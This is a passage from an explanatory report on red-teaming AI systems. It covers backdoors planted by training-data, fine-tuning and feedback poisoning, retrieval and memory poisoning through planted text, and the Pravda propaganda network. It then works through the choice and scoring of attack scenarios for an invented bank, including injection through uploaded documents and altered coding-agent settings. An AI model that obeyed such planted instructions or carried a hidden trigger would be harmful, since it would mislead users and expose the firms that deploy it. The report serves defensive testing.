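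The researchers then had the models continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the results. They regarded an increase of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

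| Model | Training data | Poisoned share | In other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | One token in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | One token in 619,000 |

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, whereas one person could publish 250 documents in an afternoon.

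However, the gibberish produced in these experiments is only a nuisance, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model tested was also tiny by 2026 standards; Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more than 200 times its size.

The researchers also did not put the poisoned models through the safety training that commercial chatbots receive after pre-training. They describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive such training as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

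Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters, which might well remove a page of random tokens. Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider could get material into a dataset, and Souly and colleagues showed how few poisoned documents a simple backdoor needs. Neither team carried out the whole attack, from a public web page to a finished chatbot.

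### Fine-tuning examples and feedback

Fewer people can write fine-tuning data than web pages, but each fine-tuning example influences the finished model's behavior more directly. Much of this data comes from contractors, whom an attacker might bribe or infiltrate. A disloyal employee could also add poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues did produce harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made very little difference, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. Without the trigger, the models still refused, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected the harmful behaviour.

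Red Hat, a software company, describes a case relevant to the online shop. A supplier fine-tunes a support chatbot that works normally until a customer types a rare phrase, which makes it reveal internal details. Red Hat calls this a "real-world example" but names neither the supplier nor the victim, so an analyst should treat it as an illustration.

Attackers can also poison the feedback used to train a model. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to produce the kind they choose. An attacker among those people could choose the harmful answer whenever the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that this can plant a backdoor. But none of the feedback studies that Souly and colleagues review varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the fixed-number rule may not apply. If the shop trained its assistant on customers' ratings, the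 fraud gang could open a few accounts and rate every generous refund as excellent.

### Retrieved documents

Poisoning a retrieved document makes the model repeat a false statement that the software passes to it, without changing the model itself. The software represents each document and question as a list of numbers, then fetches the documents whose lists are most similar to the question's. The planted text must therefore resemble the question closely enough to be fetched, and also lead the model to repeat the false statement.

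Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, handled these two requirements separately. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for such systems.) GPT-4 wrote a false passage of about 30 words, and the researchers put the question itself in front, since nothing resembles a question more closely. They added five such texts for each of 100 factual questions. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 model:

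| Collection | Texts in the collection | Correct answers before the attack | Attacker's answer after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

On Natural Questions, the false passage alone produced the false answer 69% of the time, compared with 3% for the question alone. The attacker could not see the collection or query the system.

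These success rates depend on a setup that favours the attacker. The system fetched five texts per question, the same number the attacker had planted, and on Natural Questions 96% of the fetched texts were poisoned. A system that fetches twenty texts, or that prioritises trusted publishers, might be much harder to fool.

The attacker also had to know the question in advance. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a simple attack with the same weakness, because its planted text just joins the question, the correct answer and the false answer. In a more elaborate version, a language model writes false background knowledge meant to affect related questions too.

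A dishonest seller could post product reviews that make the shop's assistant falsely say a kettle has a ten-year guarantee. The assistant could start giving this answer the same day, as soon as the shop's software indexed the reviews, and would stop once staff deleted them and updated the index.

### Stored memory

Some agents save notes about a user or a task and read them again later. Planted instructions in an email or web page can make an agent save a false note, which remains after the conversation ends. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on ChatGPT. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to make assistants remember the companies as trusted sources. These companies wanted assistants to recommend them, but a criminal could use the same method.

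At the shop, one false note saying that a customer may have refunds without returning the goods could be enough, since the assistant would read it whenever that customer wrote. The email that caused the note may be weeks old by then, so staff who look only at the latest conversation would not find the attack. Published work has tested memory poisoning much less than retrieval poisoning, so a red team should treat the shop's case as an assumption, not a demonstrated result.

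### The Pravda network

The best-known claim that a state is poisoning AI systems concerns Pravda, a network of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's real target might be AI models, and called this tactic "LLM grooming".

A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, said it had confirmed the strategy. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real response in 18.22%, according to the full figures reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

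Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in an innocent, a leading and a malign way | 13 prompts, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that supported a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |

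The two teams used different chatbots, claims and wording, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots had improved. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and failed to distinguish claims the chatbot repeated from claims it flagged as disinformation. Their own 5% isn't a rate for ordinary users either, because they also chose prompts to match known false claims.

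They attribute most of the problem to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. Only four used the link to support a false claim.

This pattern fits data voids, but it would also fit grooming, since anyone who floods the web will succeed first on subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies material wholesale, whether or not Western media have reported the story, and that a deliberate attempt to fill gaps would be more selective. This argument is weak because a network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 can fill many gaps without choosing them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting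 data voids, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

Later studies support the view that gaps in coverage matter. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little mainstream coverage, and found that about 70% of answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers about that year's Latvian election from four AI search assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the citations mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. A citation is weaker evidence than a repeated claim,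 because an assistant may cite a site to contradict it.

These tests mostly measure what chatbots find when they search, and provide little evidence that Pravda's articles changed what any model learned in training. The 250-document study doesn't support the claim that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, although a Czech news article, Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, cites it as evidence for this. The study's trigger was a rare phrase with no competing text, whereas a false claim about Ukraine competes with everything else people have written about the subject.

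#### Evidence of intent

The case for intent is circumstantial. The German broadcaster DW reports NewsGuard's figure that some Pravda pages get only about 1,000 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million visits to the Russian state channel RT. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* says the sites were so unpleasant to use that they hardly seemed meant for people. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But NewsGuard's summary doesn't establish that Dougan speaks for the people who run Pravda.

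Sites without readers can have other uses. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda pages, which may get around restrictions on sanctioned outlets such as RT. The operators may also want to show their funders a large number of articles. The American Sunlight Project itself wrote only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

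Orders, contracts or payments that mention chatbots would be much better evidence. So would records showing that the operators tested chatbots and rewrote pages the chatbots had ignored. Pages that the sites served to AI crawlers but hid from human visitors would also be much better evidence.

#### Evidence of effect

Showing that the Pravda network changed a chatbot's answers requires a comparison. To test for an effect through retrieval, a developer can ask the same questions with Pravda sites allowed and then blocked. If the false answers persist when the sites are blocked, the chatbot must be getting them elsewhere. To test for an effect through training, testers can turn off web search and ask about claims that first appeared on Pravda sites. To confirm that training on the network's articles caused the false answers, the developer would have to train two otherwise identical models,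 one without those articles, which is expensive even for a small model.

The size of the effect on the public is even more uncertain. The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. It multiplied survey data on chatbot use by figures such as the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches, so an error in any of them would affect the total.

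An attacker profile lists the mass publishing and the citations in chatbot answers as observed, and the aim of influencing chatbots as inferred. The field for an effect on training stays empty.

### Rehearsing poisoning safely

As in an insider exercise, the red team poisons a copy of the training system rather than the real one:

1. Engineers copy the data pipeline, including its filters, and train a small model on the result. To save money, they can resume training from a saved version of a larger model, as Souly and colleagues did for their language-switching test.
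2. The team chooses a harmless trigger and behaviour. For example, a made-up word might make the model answer in German. Each poisoned document gets a hidden serial number, which goes on a list that the defenders can't see.
3. A tester adds the documents by the route that the attacker in the profile would use. For an outsider this might be a test website, and for a dishonest contractor an ordinary contractor's account.
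4. Before training starts, the team counts how many documents the filters removed and checks whether the defenders can trace the rest to their source.
5. After training, the defenders receive several pairs of models, one poisoned and one clean in each, and have to pick out the poisoned ones without knowing the trigger. With five pairs, they have only a 3% chance of getting all of them right by guessing.
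6. The defenders remove the backdoor, and the tester tries the trigger again.

Checking a random sample by hand is a useful way to find poisoned data in a small dataset, but it is almost useless in a large one. If 250 of the 10,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of them. A pre-training set of 260 billion tokens might contain 260 million documents. If 250 of those are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing any. Records of where each document came from are more useful at that scale, since a reviewer can examine all the documents from one suspicious source together.

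The tester can evaluate the finished model with three measures from the 250-document study: how often the trigger works, how often the model behaves normally without it, and how often the model behaves normally when a similar but different phrase appears. A backdoor that similar phrases also activate is easier to find by accident. Banerjee and Aarne warn of backdoors that need several triggers at once, such as American coding conventions together with a particular company's name. A developer's internal tests might never combine those triggers, so the team can include one such backdoor in a later round.

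Removal also needs its own test. Deleting the poisoned documents from the dataset does not change a model already trained on them. The defenders have to restore a version saved before that training, or continue training on clean text and hope the backdoor fades. Restoring a saved version is more reliable but discards all the legitimate training since then, so the team should record how much was lost.

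#### Testing retrieval and memory

Retrieval poisoning is easier to rehearse than training-data poisoning because the team doesn't have to train a model. The team copies the document index and adds marked false statements to the copy. The statements describe an invented product so that they can't mislead customers if one reaches the live index.

The choice of poisoned texts can make a filter look much better than it is. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) report in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that at least eight of 21 published evaluations used poison that contained the target question word for word. They rebuilt one published filter and removed the question from the poisoned texts. The system still retrieved 93% of these texts, but the share that the filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. The team should therefore include some poisoned texts that don't repeat the question and that match honest documents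 in length.

A filter can also do harm. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports the share of poisoned texts removed, the share of clean texts removed by mistake, and the accuracy of the answers, all of which the shop can measure. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares answers to the same question with clean and poisoned documents, each with and without the defence. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are false without a filter and 15 with it. The net reduction is 25, but a question-by-question comparison might show that the filter prevented 30 false answers and caused five new ones, perhaps because it removed a clean document that would have corrected the model.

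To test memory, a tester sends the copy of the assistant an email that should make it save a harmless false note, such as a preference for green wrapping paper. A week later, a different tester places an order in a new conversation. If the assistant offers green paper, staff have to find the note, trace it to the email and delete it. The tester then repeats the order, because the assistant may have copied the note into a summary elsewhere.

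### What a short exercise misses

A typical exercise lasts a few weeks, but months may pass before a developer collects poisoned web text, trains on it and releases the model. In a two-week test on the live pipeline, the team would probably see no effect even if the attack had worked. The backdoor may also become active only after the model has been trained on enough poisoned documents, so a test halfway through training can miss an attack that later succeeds.

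Resuming from a saved model takes less time but makes the test less realistic, because the poisoned documents arrive close together and late in training, with little clean text after them to weaken the backdoor. In the language-switching experiment, one backdoor at first faded faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps of clean training, so a single measurement could have ranked them either way, depending on when it was taken.

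Slow changes without a trigger are even harder to detect. A hostile contractor might add a few slanted examples each month, and a network like Pravda can publish for years. Any single week's data may look normal, and if the team compares each new model only with the previous one, it may never see a large change. The team can instead keep an old model as a baseline and compare every new release with it on a fixed set of questions.

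The team can also keep part of the exercise running by placing marked, harmless pages on a test site and checking every few months whether they have reached the training data. Carlini and colleagues note that dataset downloaders ignore requests to stay away, so the site should block every crawler except the company's own. When the next model is ready, the tester tries the trigger after pre-training, after fine-tuning and just before release.

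## Choosing which attacks to rehearse

Rehearsing every known attack on AI systems would take a red team years, so it has to pick a few. It can start with the attacks that each type of attacker has already carried out. In this table, "observed" means that an investigator, a developer or the attacker has reported an attack of this kind by this type of attacker. "Demonstrated" means that researchers have carried out an attack that would serve this attacker's purpose. "Only conceivable" means that nobody has published such a report or demonstration.

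| Attacker | Prompt injection | Copying a model through queries | Theft of weights | Data poisoning | Tampering with AI software, settings or prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed group | Observed, direct only (UNC2814) | Demonstrated | Only conceivable | Demonstrated; Pravda's aim is disputed | Observed (MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE) |
| Criminal | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Observed (extortionists who stole models) | Demonstrated | Observed (TeamPCP) |
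| Hacktivist | Demonstrated | Only conceivable | Only conceivable | Observed, as attempts (Poison Fountain) | Observed, if the Amazon Q intruder was a protester |
| Insider | Demonstrated | Only conceivable | Only conceivable; Ding took designs | Demonstrated | Observed, if an employee changed Grok's prompt |
| Competing company | Observed (MiniMax, according to US agencies) | Observed | Only conceivable | Observed, in assistants' memory | Only conceivable |

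Tampering has the best record of observed cases, although two of the four depend on an unproved identity. Researchers have studied prompt injection far more than attackers are known to have used it. Researchers rarely stage thefts of model weights, so the weight-theft column has no entries between "observed" and "only conceivable".

Cunningham and Dotter present the maturity filter in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue as a way to set priorities, but the filter rates a technique regardless of who uses it. A team also can't just rehearse every technique marked "observed", because some won't apply to its systems. For instance, competitors have copied chatbots, but a company that rents its chatbot has no model of its own for them to copy.

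### An invented bank

The following bank is invented, and so are its numbers and scores. It has three AI systems:

- A public assistant answers questions on the bank's website and reads documents that customers upload, such as payslips. It runs on a rented model and also writes summaries of the documents for staff.
- A fraud model checks every payment and blocks suspicious ones. Thirty analysts review a sample of payments, sometimes with the help of the assistant's summaries, and label each one "fraud" or "honest". The bank retrains the model on these labels every month.
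- Coding agents help 400 developers write the bank's software. All of them use Claude Code, half in the VS Code editor and half in Cursor.

### Listing targets and finding routes

European financial regulators already have a procedure, called TIBER-EU, for choosing scenarios. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) tells analysts to start with the functions that matter most to the bank and its sector. For each function, they ask which attackers would target it and why. They rank the attackers by intent and capability and explain why they left others out.

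The invented bank has four things worth attacking: its payments, its customers' documents, the code and keys its developers handle, and its reputation. A fraud gang wants to move stolen money past the fraud model. State-backed thieves and other criminals want the keys, and a hacktivist wants to embarrass the bank.

The team then looks for routes to each target. It can draw an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways to reach it on branches below. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies these trees to systems that contain language models. It bases an attack's likelihood on every step on the path and its consequence on the goal. This prevents a team from calling an attack likely just because the first step is easy. For example, anyone can upload a payslip with hidden instructions, but the instructions achieve little if the assistant can't reach anything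 valuable.

The fraud gang has at least four routes past the fraud model:

- send test payments, use the results to build a copy of the model, and search the copy for payments that get through
- bribe an analyst to label the gang's payments "honest"
- steal the model file through a developer's computer
- deceive customers into making the payments themselves

### Striking out routes

The team can drop attack routes that are closed to the attacker. The tampered Claude Code extension of October 2026 appeared on Open VSX. Cursor depends on that marketplace because Microsoft reserves its own for Microsoft products, according to Help Net Security. No malicious version has been reported on Microsoft's marketplace. If all 400 developers used VS Code with that marketplace, the team could drop this route, but 200 of them use Cursor, so it has to stay.

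Other attacks are possible but pointless, because an easier method achieves the same result. An attacker could make subtle changes to a scanned payslip that cause the assistant to misread the salary, but it is easier to change the number in an image editor. A competitor who wants the assistant's model can rent it from the same developer instead of stealing it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* criticises AI red teams for overlooking these easier methods.

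Deceiving customers is also easier than copying the fraud model, but the team keeps the copying attack on its list because a copy could help the gang with thousands of payments, including those that customers have been tricked into making.

The team should record why it ruled out each route, because closing an easy route can make a harder one worthwhile for attackers. For example, if the bank starts checking payslips for signs of editing, the team should reconsider the subtle alteration it had ruled out.

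### Scoring five scenarios

Suppose that five scenarios remain. A simple way to rank them is to multiply three numbers:

score = strength of evidence × ease of access × consequence

Evidence scores 5 if the attack has been observed, 2 if researchers have demonstrated it and 1 if it is only conceivable. Access ranges from 1 for a position very few people could reach to 5 for an attack anyone on the internet can try. Consequence ranges from 1 for a nuisance to 5 for losses that could threaten the bank.

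| Scenario | Evidence | Access | Consequence | Score | Score without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned package reaches a coding agent | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| Altered agent settings | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 | 12 |
| Insider's false labels | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Protest injection | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Extraction of the fraud model | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

**Poisoned package.** TeamPCP and the unidentified attacker behind the October extension both spread altered software through public channels. Anyone can publish a package, but a developer or an agent still has to install it. The consequence score is 4 because developers' computers hold keys and source code. However, installation may give the attacker less than they want. According to Cursor, the October extension lacked the administrator rights it needed to turn on remote login on most Mac and Windows computers.

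**Altered settings.** *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news article, reports that MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE could alter Claude Code's settings only after it had reached its victims' internal repositories. On that basis, access would score a 2.

Initial access was easier in a similar campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* reports on UNK_DeadDrop, a group that the security company Proofpoint considers likely to be North Korean. In April and May 2026, the group sent more than 250 emails to developers at almost 100 organisations, some of them in finance. The emails led to fake coding tasks with a hidden settings file for the editor, rather than for a coding agent. The file ran the attackers' code when a developer opened the folder. VS Code first asked whether the developer trusted the folder, while Cursor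 ran the code without asking. That would justify a 4 for access, so the team settles on 3.

The consequence could be worse than a single infected computer. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) describes worms that spread between repositories by poisoning coding assistants' settings. Tenable sells security products, so the team might want a second source before raising the score to 5.

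**False labels.** Thirty analysts can already label payments, although few would misuse that access. If one did, the model might learn to pass the gang's payments from any account and could keep doing so for months. Researchers have shown that false labels can cause a model to make errors, but none of the known insider cases involves a fraud analyst.

**Protest injection.** Anyone can open the public chat and try to get an offensive answer. The bank would get a week of bad press but would probably lose little money.

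Tramèr and colleagues used extraction attacks to copy models of a similar kind, but each query to this model is a payment, and a long series of odd payments might itself look like fraud.

### Faults in the score

The scores look more exact than they are, because the evidence doesn't show that an observed attack should count for 5 and a demonstrated one for 2. If observed attacks counted for 3 instead, altered settings would fall to 36 and rank below false labels, which would still score 40.

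The score also depends on who the team assumes the attacker is. If the team imagines a gang that still has to find a corrupt analyst, it might reduce access from 4 to 2, which halves the score for false labels to 20. Published assessments have the same problem. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives wasting a model's tokens different severity scores in two tables, because it assumes in one that the attacker needs high privileges and in the other that he needs none.

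Multiplying the factors also counts some things twice. People try easy attacks more often, so investigators see and report more of them. An easy attack, such as a poisoned package, therefore scores higher under both "access" and "evidence". Consequence can also be counted twice, since expensive damage brings in investigators who write reports.

Rare disasters end up near the bottom of the ranking. Suppose an administrator secretly replaces the fraud model with one that approves every payment. No such case is known and very few people could do it, so the score is 1 × 1 × 5 = 5, a quarter of the score for an embarrassing chat message. The disaster might cost a thousand times as much as the message, but the five-point scale rates it only two and a half times as high.

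The bank can still use the score to start a discussion if the team writes a reason beside each number. It should separately review every scenario with a consequence of 5, however low the total. For the replaced model, a quick check of whether one person alone can put a new model into service may be enough for now.

### Ranking without the evidence

Without the evidence factor, false labels move from third place to first, and the other four scenarios keep their order. Poisoned packages and altered settings therefore rank above false labels only because people have reported such attacks. The bank has to decide how much weight to give those reports.

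Reports about fraud analysts may be lacking because almost no analysts carry out this attack, or because banks fail to notice it and don't publish the cases they find. The evidence score is low either way, but it is useful information about likelihood if the first explanation is right and mainly reflects how hard the attack is to detect if the second is.

Some choices don't depend on how far the bank trusts the reports. The poisoned package is in the top two either way, and extraction comes last, so the bank can postpone extraction.

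### From ranking to short list

The three highest-scoring attacks would make a poor exercise. Two of them, a poisoned package and altered settings, put the attacker's code on a developer's computer, so rehearsing both would test many of the same defences. None of the three would make a service unavailable, so the exercise would not cover that kind of attack.

Under TIBER-EU, analysts normally propose at least six scenarios in outline, and the bank chooses at least three. Together, the chosen scenarios have to cover loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The ECB also wants the bank to consider whether testers can carry out each scenario, how varied the attackers' motives are, and what the bank hopes to learn.

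The fictional bank has recently introduced central rules for Claude Code and wants to know whether they work, so it chooses the altered-settings attack, with the poisoned package as a fallback. It also chooses false labels to test integrity. To test availability, it combines the protest injection with a flood of long requests to the assistant, because pro-Russian hacktivists are known to flood websites.

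### Attacks that nobody has reported

The strongest objection to choosing attacks this way is that threat intelligence describes the past and leaves out whatever nobody detected. Suppose that 20 banks suffer a poisoned package and 20 others have an analyst who enters false labels. If 90% of the first group and 5% of the second notice and report the attack, there will be 18 reports of poisoned packages and one of false labels. The two attacks are equally common, but anyone who counted reports would think poisoned packages were 18 times as common.

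Defenders can miss an attack even when they have the evidence. Google describes a malicious settings file, packaged as a coding challenge, that somebody uploaded to its scanning service, VirusTotal. The security engines there did not flag it for several days. A more patient attacker, such as UNC6508, can stay out of public reports for years.

Past attacks can still be a useful guide despite the objection. North Korean groups have approached developers with fake recruiters and poisoned tools since at least 2022, so a bank that prepared for those earlier attacks would have been partly ready for UNK_DeadDrop. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers mostly still exploit known, unrepaired flaws, only faster and on a larger scale, according to the Hindustan Times. But his judgement is also based on detected attacks, so it can't establish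 how many went undetected.

#### Reserving some of the effort

The usual reply is to reserve part of the exercise for attacks that nobody has reported. The ECB tells analysts not to rely on historical data alone and lets the bank include a "scenario X", built around an attack that may appear in future. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) narrows a long list of scenarios by historical data and plausibility, then adds some novel elements for variety. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* also leaves room for speculative attacks.

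The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers tests that authorities require of certain financial firms, allows no more than one of the chosen scenarios to be "non-threat-led". A bank that runs three scenarios can therefore use up to a third of them for speculative attacks.

An examiner could object that the invented bank's false-labels scenario is speculative. The bank could reply that criminals bribed support agents at Coinbase, so such attackers exist, even though nobody has reported them using bribed agents this way.

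To find a scenario for the reserve, the team can ask the engineers where one AI system's output becomes another's input. At the bank, the assistant's summaries go to the fraud analysts. A fraudster could upload a document with hidden instructions that make the assistant describe suspicious transfers as salary. An analyst who trusted the summary would label the transfers "honest", and the fraud model would learn from that label at the end of the month, so the fraudster would have poisoned the model without bribing anyone. Researchers have demonstrated injection and false labels separately, but no published case combines them in this way.

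#### What the reserve leaves open

Nobody has shown how large the reserve should be. The Commission's limit is a rule for supervised tests, and it applies to the number of scenarios rather than to hours or money. A bank with many unusual systems might need to reserve more than a third, while one that still fails against attacks from last year's reports might do better to devote nearly all its testing to those.

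Testers read the same reports as everybody else, so the attacks they invent may resemble known ones. People from outside security can help. A fraud analyst, for example, may know which labels colleagues never check.

The results are also hard to interpret. If the document trick fails, the bank learns very little about other unreported attacks. If it works, the bank has found a real weakness but doesn't know how likely a fraudster is to discover it, so it has no good basis for deciding whether to fix this weakness before one that criminals already exploit.

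A rehearsal also cannot show whether somebody has already carried out the attack. To find out, the bank would have to search its own records, for instance by having a second analyst relabel a sample of last year's payments.

### A finished scenario

The scenario for altered settings contains the main items in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025). Testers may combine several attackers with similar aims, so the plan takes its opening from UNK_DeadDrop and its later steps from MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. "Flags" are the things the testers must reach, and a "leg-up" is help the bank gives them if they get stuck.

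| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Thieves modelled on two suspected North Korean groups |
| Motive | Credentials and money (inferred from both groups' targets). Interest in this bank's payment keys: assumed |
| Function attacked | Payments, through the repositories that hold the payment software |
| Possible harm | Loss of confidential keys; unauthorised changes to payment code |
| Starting position | An email address and a public GitHub account; no access to the bank |
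| Flags | Code runs on a developer's computer; an altered settings file enters an internal repository; a decoy payment key leaves the bank |
| Defences tested | Central rules for Claude Code; review of settings files; alarms on keys and new access tokens |
| Leg-ups | A test laptop with a developer's normal permissions after two weeks; a copy of the repository if reviewers reject the altered file |
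| Success | The testers use the decoy key from outside, and nobody blocks it within 24 hours (the deadline is assumed) |
| Safety limits | The script records only the time and the computer's name and reads only the decoy key; it stops working on a fixed date; testers may not open personal files or change live payment code |

The attack has five steps:

1. A tester emails ten developers, five of whom use Cursor, and asks them to review some open-source code. UNK_DeadDrop used this pretext as well as fake jobs, and it is less likely to upset staff than a false job offer.
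2. A developer opens the folder, and the harmless script runs. If nobody opens it, the testers try the poisoned package and then ask for the laptop.
3. With that developer's permissions, the tester submits a changed Claude Code settings file to an internal repository.
4. A second developer opens the repository and starts Claude Code. If the altered settings take effect, the script runs again and reads the decoy key.
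5. The tester uses the key from a computer outside the bank.

Step 4 tests the bank's new rules. Anthropic lets companies manage Claude Code's settings centrally, and user and project settings cannot override the managed ones. But the bank still has to write a rule that covers this behaviour. If the script runs, the team should check whether the rule was missing or never reached that developer's computer, because the two faults need different fixes.

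Reviewers may well reject the file at step 3. If they do, the testers record that the review worked and continue in the copy of the repository, so the bank also learns what would have happened if a reviewer had approved the file.

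## Running the exercise and measuring the result

The bank has a plan for its altered-settings attack and now needs rules for carrying it out. Financial regulators already have detailed rules for tests based on threat intelligence. They wrote those rules for computer systems in general, so a bank that tests AI has to add some of its own.

### How financial regulators run a test

The Bank of England started CBEST in 2014. A CBEST test has four phases: the bank and its supervisors agree on the scope, an intelligence company studies the likely attackers, a testing company attacks live systems, and everyone reviews the results. In 2018, the ECB and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, which works similarly.

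The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for many large firms. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must undergo a "threat-led penetration test" at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's 2025 regulation sets out the detailed rules. The ECB (2025) notes in a guide for these banks that only DORA and the Commission's rules are binding, so TIBER-EU serves as a handbook.

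A test involves five parties:

- The control team is a small group of employees who manage the test. Apart from the bank's top management, nobody else at the bank knows about it.
- The blue team is everyone who defends the bank, including staff at its suppliers. They learn of the test only after the attacks have ended.
- The threat intelligence provider studies the bank and its likely attackers, and always comes from outside the bank.
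- The testers carry out the attacks. Some firms may use their own employees, but significant banks may not.
- A test manager from the supervising authority follows every phase and approves the main documents.

One company may supply both the intelligence and the testers, but the two groups must work separately, and the analysts may not report to the testers. This makes it harder for testers to steer the threat report toward attacks they already know.

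The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) and the Commission's regulation give nearly the same timetable:

| Phase | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank forms the control team, chooses the functions to test and hires the providers | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | The provider writes a targeted threat report and proposes scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Red-team test | The testers write a plan, then attack | 2 to 3 weeks for the plan; at least 12 weeks for the attacks |
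| Closure | Both sides write reports and replay the attacks; the bank plans repairs | Up to 10 weeks for the reports and replay, then up to 8 for the summary and repair plan |

A test that uses all this time takes more than a year, so the bank's assistant may well be running on a different model by the end.

The targeted threat report covers the bank as well as its attackers. The provider looks for employees' leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, vulnerable software, and anything staff have posted online that an attacker could use. For the invented bank, the provider should also look for leaked keys to the rented model and developers' posts that mention their coding agents.

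After the attacks, the testers list which flags they reached, which methods failed and what help they received. The blue team then goes through the same steps and adds what it detected, with the matching log entries. Both teams work through this timeline together in a replay, and the testers explain what they could have done with more time. The teams then hold a "purple team" exercise, in which attackers and defenders try alternatives together, and the test ends without a pass or fail grade.

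Neither the Commission's regulation nor the ECB's chapters on how to run a test mention AI, but AI components can still be in scope because both texts cover any computer system that supports a critical function. The bank's fraud model supports payments, so the bank can include it and set a flag for it. However, the rules don't require anyone on the team to have attacked a model before. Under the regulation, external testers need a manager with five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and two colleagues with two years each. A team that meets these requirements might still ignore the fraud model because nobody on it knows how to attack it.

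### What AI changes

#### Outputs that vary

Many conventional flaws work every time, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently on each run. An attack that succeeded earlier in the exercise may therefore fail when the red team replays it for the defenders. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends randomised tests under varying conditions for this reason.

The testers should decide how many trials to run before they start, and report all of them. For each trial, they record the full input, any retrieved documents, the model version, its settings and the answer. At the replay, they first show the blue team the record of the successful attack, then repeat the attack 20 times so that nobody concludes from one failed attempt that the problem is gone.

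#### Faults without a patch

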